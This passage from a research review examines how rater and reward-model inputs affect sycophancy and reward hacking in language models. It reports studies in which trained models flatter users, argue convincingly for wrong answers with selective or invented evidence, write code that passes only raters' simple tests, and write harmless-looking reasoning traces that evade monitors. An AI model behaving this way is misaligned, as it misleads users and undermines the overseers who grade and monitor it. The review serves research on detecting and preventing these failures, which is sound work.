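Naveed and Fain included a model with no special instructions, which is closer to what people normally use. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss three policy questions with it, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They separately tested each version's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. The last two columns show average ratings on five-point scales relative to the accuracy-first version,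 after statistical adjustment.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Put agreement first | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Ratings didn't differ significantly among the other three, although accuracy fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly across versions.

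These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and participants never saw the accuracy test. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because it was blunt. Still, a developer who chose between these versions by satisfaction alone would have had no reason to reject the one that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

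In five studies with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that most people chose sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. A single thumbs-up doesn't show which of these a rater is rewarding. Separate questions, such as "Did you feel understood?" and "Was the advice sound?", would at least let a developer train on the answers to the second.

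### Warning labels

A developer could also warn people that a model may flatter them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first banner only identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

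The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity (by 0.11 standard deviations) and moral trustworthiness (by 0.16 to 0.18). Neither warning clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People still felt just as understood and validated.

The evidence that warnings have no influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. For people's belief that they were right, the 95% intervals for the two sycophancy warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. The experiment does rule out a worthwhile benefit from the strongest warning on people's willingness to repair the relationship.

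For grading, a bigger limitation is that everyone talked to the sycophantic model. The results would look the same if the warning made raters grade every answer slightly lower, which wouldn't change how honest and sycophantic models rank. To test whether a warning improves judgment, researchers would need to put it above answers from both honest and sycophantic models. A general banner also gives raters nothing to check, whereas a note that the model had told the landlord the opposite would give them a specific reason to doubt this reply.

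### What people notice

People can recognise strong flattery when asked about it. Yu and Rau collected 1,003 valid questionnaires from people who read about workplace or personal conflicts and read AI replies at five levels of support for the user. The lowest level was critical, the middle one mildly supportive and the highest effusive. Ratings of sycophancy rose with each level, especially sharply between mild support and openly taking the user's side.

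Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the replies became more flattering. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding of higher trust in approving replies, but they compared those replies with disapproving ones, which also did poorly in Yu and Rau's study. Yu and Rau also made their most flattering replies deliberately extreme, and each person rated a series of replies, which made the contrast easier to see. A model that takes the user's side in measured language could avoid the lower ratings that extreme flattery received.

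People may notice sycophancy much less while they are busy with a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, without any hint that the two might differ. Twelve noticed no difference. The others mentioned traits that only indirectly pointed to sycophancy, and participants didn't notice when sycophancy had led them to rely too much on the chatbot. One said they had been too absorbed in the task to tell the chatbots apart.

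Twenty-four people are too few to estimate how often users miss sycophancy. But the contrast with Yu and Rau suggests that whether people notice it depends on what they are asked as well as what they are shown. A rater whose instructions mention sycophancy is more likely to notice it than a user who clicks thumbs-up after getting help with her work.

### Judging as the user or as an outsider

A rater can judge a reply as if she were the user or as an outside reader, who has less reason to enjoy any flattery in it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) studied what outside readers perceive, using three samples totalling 877 people. Each participant read one conversation and rated the chatbot's behaviour. In the second and third samples, some chatbots were instructed to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user.

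The outsiders rated the flattering chatbots as clearly more sycophantic than the challenging ones. On a five-point scale, the average sycophancy scores were 4.09 and 2.70 in one sample, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the next. The outsiders' ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call excitement, obsequiousness (eagerness to win favour) and uncritical agreement. The table shows how each correlated with trust in the chatbot and with the rated quality of its information. Each cell gives the correlations for both samples, where 0 means no relation.

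| Sign | Example from the scale | Correlation with trust | Correlation with information quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | Appeared excited to engage | +0.24, +0.25 | +0.26, +0.26 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01, +0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |

People read excitement as a good sign and obvious flattery as a bad one. They noticed uncritical agreement, and in the second sample they scored the flattering chatbots at 4.46 for it and the challenging ones at 2.70. But it made almost no difference to their trust or to their view of the information. If these people gave a reply an overall grade, they would therefore mark it down for obvious flattery but not for failing to question a user's account. A developer who wants to record that failure has to ask about it directly, for example with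 "Did the reply leave a doubtful assumption unchallenged?"

These are correlations, so they don't prove that excitement raises trust. They also don't show that outsiders are better judges than users. Cheng's participants, who called approving models objective, saw different conversations and answered different questions from Rehani's. A fair comparison would have users and outsiders grade the same conversations with the same questions.

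Taking the user's point of view may be enough to produce the bias. Cheng's participants rated approving replies higher even when the dispute was imaginary. Some developers ask raters to choose as if they had written the user's message, which could introduce the same bias. To detect sycophancy, it seems safer to ask raters for an outsider's judgment and measure the user's satisfaction separately.

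An outside rater still reads only the tenant's side of his dispute with the landlord. Unlike him, she doesn't know whether he left out an earlier agreement about viewings. Like the model, she may agree with him because his account makes him look right. Showing her the landlord's version would help her avoid this and detect a model that changes sides.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The sycophantic GPT-4o update from the first section, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, had favourable A/B test results. OpenAI says its offline evaluations, which it runs before releasing a model, also generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. Only some expert testers had doubts.

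Those doubts were about the model's tone and style, and the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it went with the numbers. In a blog post about the episode, the programmer Simon Willison called this the biggest mistake. He also notes that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix before restoring the older version.

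OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Another problem with this feedback is that each user sees only their own conversation. Suppose 100 tenants and 100 landlords ask about a disputed viewing, and 80% click thumbs-up when the model takes their side but only 40% do when it doesn't. A model that always sides with the tenants gets 120 thumbs-up, an approval rate of 60%. A model that sides with whoever is asking gets 160, or 80%. An A/B test would show a 20-point gain for the second model, and no user would have seen that it told tenants and landlords opposite things.

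Adding users would make that result more precise but no less misleading. A paired test could detect the sycophancy with a few dozen disputes, because it compares what the model tells people on opposite sides of each dispute.

### Whether raters' preferences cause sycophancy

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, because there is evidence that people reward agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained with rewards for answers that a program can check.

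The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, the second measures how often it agrees with a user's stated opinion, and the third measures its social sycophancy. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
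| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from the training stage where a program checks the answers, which doesn't use raters' preferences. So preference training can't be the main source of sycophancy in these models, at least not directly.

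Preference training could still be an indirect source of sycophancy, because larger models that had been through it wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't trace this influence. The experiment also isn't a clean test of human raters, because training recipes like these often use AI models to choose the preferred answers. And where a fine-tuned model already agreed with users 92% of the time, preference training couldn't increase agreement much.

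Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference data triggered it to a similar degree, but there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. That makes fine-tuning a plausible source of the sycophancy, though the volume of data doesn't show how much each example changes a model. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preferences also leaned towards sycophancy.

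*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers people preferred with the alternatives in three datasets, using an AI grader to score how strongly each answer supported or challenged the user's claim. The grader had matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
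|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People had a modest preference for agreement, often in cases where the user was right. The results diverged for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in their questions as well as their raters, so the instructions can't explain all of the variation. Still, the results vary too much to support a general claim that people prefer flattery.

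Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on these choices could add about 0.36 points for agreement, much like the bonus for confident wording in the earlier example. Even if the user was right every time the more agreeable answer won, the model could learn the simpler rule that agreement raises the score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest checking how much the preference data rewards agreement with valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing it before training.

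Together, the two papers weaken the claim that raters' preferences create sycophancy, but not the claim that they can increase it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that they did so in a model that had already been through several stages of training. Replacing the raters with judge models doesn't remove the risk. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rules that de-emphasised them.

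Some of the pressure toward sycophancy comes after training, from information the model has about its user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A rater who sees only the user's last message would miss this influence. She would need to see the profile or remembered conversation the model had, along with the answer it gives without that information.

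## What models learn when they are trained on what raters see

Preference data show which answers people chose, but not how a model's answers would change if it were trained to be chosen more often. To find out, researchers have to train a model on the grades and then show people its new answers. Most experiments on what raters are shown use fixed outputs instead.

Training also adds a second grader, the reward model, and the developer has to decide what input it gets. The rater might have the lease open while the reward model receives only the question and the reply. The dispute over the best-known experiment on this subject centres on a gap of this kind.

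### Training on imperfect grades

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On a programming task, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

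The researchers used small open models and three different rewards:

| Task | What earned a reward in training |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | A high score from a reward model that imitated the raters in Khan and colleagues' debate study |
| Reading, general | A high score from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena |
| Programming | Passing the benchmark's two easiest tests |

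The programming rule imitates how people check code. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with the model blindly.

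Training barely changed how often the outputs were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts considerably.

| Training reward | Change in share of outputs accepted | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

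The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reading reward, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise.

In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than right. Some of those errors come from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection even when the answer was right. Total acceptance rose by only 6 points, so raters also seem to have become less willing to accept right answers. If half the answers were right both before and after training, the published figures imply that acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points.

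Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few weak raters didn't cause the result. Raters didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and used selective or invented evidence more convincingly. The programs became harder to follow but did better on simple tests. One wrong program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the rater's first test. Running the code gave raters limited protection, because training had rewarded programs for passing the kind of test raters tended to write.

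In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report on models they rewarded for true correctness instead. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. More outputs were right, while acceptance rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing, since the reward did not depend on them, and many raters chose "unsure". On the programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the harm came mainly from the flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

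### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They found that the reward models in the reading task scored each answer and argument without the story. Such a model can score an argument on whether it sounds right, but can't check it against the text. An appendix table in the original paper shows that the story wasn't among the reward models' inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

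The model in training also received little of the story, because the software cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions lacked information needed to answer the question. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

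It is as if a model read only the first page of the tenant's lease, and a grader who hadn't seen the lease scored its reply. The model can't reliably find the right notice period, but it can learn to defend a guess. In the theory's terms, training could produce deceptive inflation but was unlikely to produce better answers.

Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the training curve in their appendix rises from 36% to 70%.

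To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a setup to see what it contributed. They kept the newer model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training.

| Setup | Model in training saw | Reward model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Start of the story | No story | About 52% → about 50% |
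| Newer model and prompts | Start of the story | No story | Stayed close to chance |
| Newer model and prompts | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |

The last two rows show that access to the text made a large difference to accuracy, but they don't show that the missing text caused the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rising reward with falling accuracy. That pattern disappeared in the ablation even though the text was still missing, so the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. The researchers didn't test these separately. Their summary goes too far in attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

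Their definition is also narrow. In the ablation, the reward still rose while accuracy stayed close to chance, which counts as manipulation in the sense used here. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human tests, so we don't know whether people would have accepted more of the model's answers.

They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise. They expect it to have the same problem, because its input didn't include the story, either in training or when it scored answers. For programming, they inspected the setup but didn't repeat the training. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They doubt that these limits explain most of the programming result, so the 18.3-point rise is the stronger evidence, though it comes from only ten raters.

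Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long document, and that judges in earlier debate experiments also worked without seeing the full story. They added that common training software often shortens inputs. But the judges in those debates were given verified quotations and often an opponent's arguments, while this reward model had neither. It also had less information than the people in the final human tests, who could see the passage.

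### What graders need from the source

Whether or not the setup was realistic, the dispute is a reason for developers to give the reward model the source material that raters see. If raters check answers against a lease that the reward model never receives, the model has to predict their grades from the answers alone. It may then reward answers for citing any clause number, correct or not, as in the first section's example.

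The size of the benefit is unknown because the reanalysis gave the text to both the model in training and the reward model. The most useful missing experiment would give the full story only to the model in training, since in many real tasks the chatbot has the whole document but the grader hasn't read it. If Wen's run with a perfect reward used the same shortened stories, then a reward based on more information reduced the harm even when the model in training had no more information.

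Raters need more than access to the source. In the main tests, raters had the passage in front of them and still accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers to reading questions after the model was trained. They had three minutes, but a passage of that length takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They needed more time or a way to find the relevant lines. The model being trained shouldn't select those lines by itself, because selective quotation was one of the habits that training made more persuasive.

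A developer can check for this problem at several stages of training by giving a few raters the source and no time limit, then comparing their verdicts with those of ordinary raters. If ordinary raters accept more and more outputs while the first group doesn't, training is improving the outputs' appearance faster than their quality.

### Critics that train with the model

When a task has no document to check against, a critique can still point the grader to an error. But if the critic never changes, the model being trained can drift towards errors that the critic misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the two together in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the reward.

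A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed Gemini model judged the solutions. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the stronger model also wrote a critique of the solution and received a higher reward for the critique when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the reasoning traces. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results of these two setups.

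| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge that saw the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge that saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program that checked the final answer | 77.3% |

The judge that saw only the solution became easier to fool. Its scores kept rising after the solver's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The judge that also saw critiques remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

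Part of the stability may come from slower training. In the critique setup, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both could make the solver slower to exploit the judge, though they wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful objection. The experiment had no human judges, and people may react differently to long critiques. Still, it shows that training can also shape a critique added to the display, so the critique needs its own checks.

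### Grading the steps

The graders in these experiments judged whether an output was right. They could also have graded the working that led to it. Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, while process supervision rewards the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward for a process with T steps as a sum:

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Each r is the score of one step, given the question and the steps so far.

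Suppose a model correctly gives the tenant's notice period as two months, but only because it added the month in clause 4 to a month's notice for repairs. Outcome supervision gives this answer full marks, and the model may repeat the mistake on a lease where it leads to a wrong answer. A grader who scores each step can mark the addition as wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the ability to locate such mistakes, even when the final answer is right, as a main attraction of process supervision.

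In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both gave similar accuracy on final answers, but feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, was better at preventing faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that reward models were clearly better at choosing correct solutions when trained with process supervision, which grades each step. For one comparison, the researchers replaced human graders with a large reward model so that they could vary the feedback while keeping the solutions the same. They trained some reward models on the large model's grades for each step, some on its grades for whole solutions, and some on a check of the final answer. Each then picked the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The reward models trained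 on step grades did best at every amount of data. Training on the large model's grades for whole solutions also worked better than training on final-answer checks, which approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

This comparison tested how well the reward models chose among solutions that another model had already written. It didn't train that model to earn higher grades, so it can't show how such training would change the steps. Under the formula, the model might learn to add unnecessary steps. If each acceptable step earns 0.2 points, a five-step solution earns 1 point, and adding five harmless steps raises that to 2. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something else limits it. The textbook adds that step rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards, and easier to exploit if developers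 define them badly.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole solution easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), a strong model wrote mathematical solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The strong model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the other for wrong solutions that fooled it, which gave the verifier harder errors to learn from. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately and the misleading role's less accurately. Training a model to convince a weaker checker therefore also changed how well it convinced people.

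These experiments graded worked solutions, which a model can write for its readers, rather than reasoning traces. A developer can ask for a clear explanation and grade it without grading the trace, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge.

### The case for hiding the trace

Safety researchers read traces to look for misbehaviour, so they want to keep traces out of the reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises an argument by Korbak and colleagues and by Shah and Dragan that a trace is valuable for oversight because training has made it useful for reaching the answer, not because training has made it look a particular way. If graders reward traces that look honest, the model can learn to make its traces look honest.

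Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when they penalised bad reasoning in a model's traces, the model kept exploiting its reward but wrote traces that looked harmless. Suppose the model's trace about the lease includes the sentence "He wants to hear one month, so I'll say that." A rater who sees it will rightly lower the grade. But if the reward covers the trace, training can remove that sentence and leave the sycophantic answer, so later raters lose their clearest warning.

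Hiding the trace doesn't fully protect it, because the same model writes the trace and the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only the final outputs but deliberately rewarded the wrong thing. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare equally good answers but earned more for favouring Gemini's. In a third, the model was rewarded for programs that passed some tests but failed at least one.

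By the end of training, the models did what the flawed reward favoured in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for models trained on the right reward. A separate AI monitor read each question and trace for signs that the model was pursuing something other than the task, and flagged only 18% of the cases where it was. On the word-limit task, the models mostly wrote in their traces about staying within the limit, even when their answers were three times the allowed length.

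A rater could catch those long answers by counting words, but she would have no equally simple check for subtler faults, such as an answer that follows the tenant's wishes when the trace before it discusses only the lease.

Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the traces more informative. They had another model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with this description included in half of the attempts, which taught the model to mention the reward in its trace. The monitor flagged 85% of the relevant cases, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the task of comparing answers. The method mostly didn't fix the underlying problem, since the models still followed the flawed reward in 79% of cases.

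*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a more general method, which rewards traces for containing information that predicts the model's output. No monitor supplies the reward, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader. The method restored useful information in several settings where traces had lost it, but its developers still want to test whether the gains survive further training. It is a compromise between leaving traces alone and rewarding them for pleasing a grader.

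Developers could also show traces to raters but keep them out of the reward model's input. Nothing would score the trace directly during training, and raters could still use it to find claims to check. But their reactions to the trace would affect their grades, as confident endings did in the user studies. The reward model would have to learn to predict those grades from features of the answer, even when the trace caused them. The same problem arises when the reward model isn't given the lease that raters used to choose between replies. It would be safer to have raters grade the answer before they see the trace and record any later change separately.

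### What AI companies do

In an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read a model's reasoning, with two exceptions. It used filters that had access to reasoning to select some of the transcripts from older models that Mythos Preview learned to imitate. A technical error also gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

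The error affected tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons, also received the reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

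Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning trace. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that the error makes the traces less trustworthy as evidence of what the model intends. According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic later put the leakage at no less than 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aims to reduce it below 0.1%. Yan and Hewitt cite a May 2026 post in which OpenAI researchers also investigated the consequences of accidentally grading reasoning during training.

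A rule against grading reasoning traces needs a technical check that the reward code can't read them. Even with that check, a model can still manipulate graders through its answers. In a test by Anthropic, its training monitors caught about 90% of known examples of reward hacking. The examples they didn't catch reliably included one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

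Anthropic also keeps its main monitoring tools and audits out of the reward. Developers could apply the same separation to what they show raters. One group would grade answers for training without seeing traces, while a smaller group would see the traces and sources and look for faults the first group missed. The second group's verdicts would have to stay out of the reward. Even then, if a developer repeatedly adjusted training until those raters stopped reporting faults, the model could learn to fit what they notice, though more slowly.
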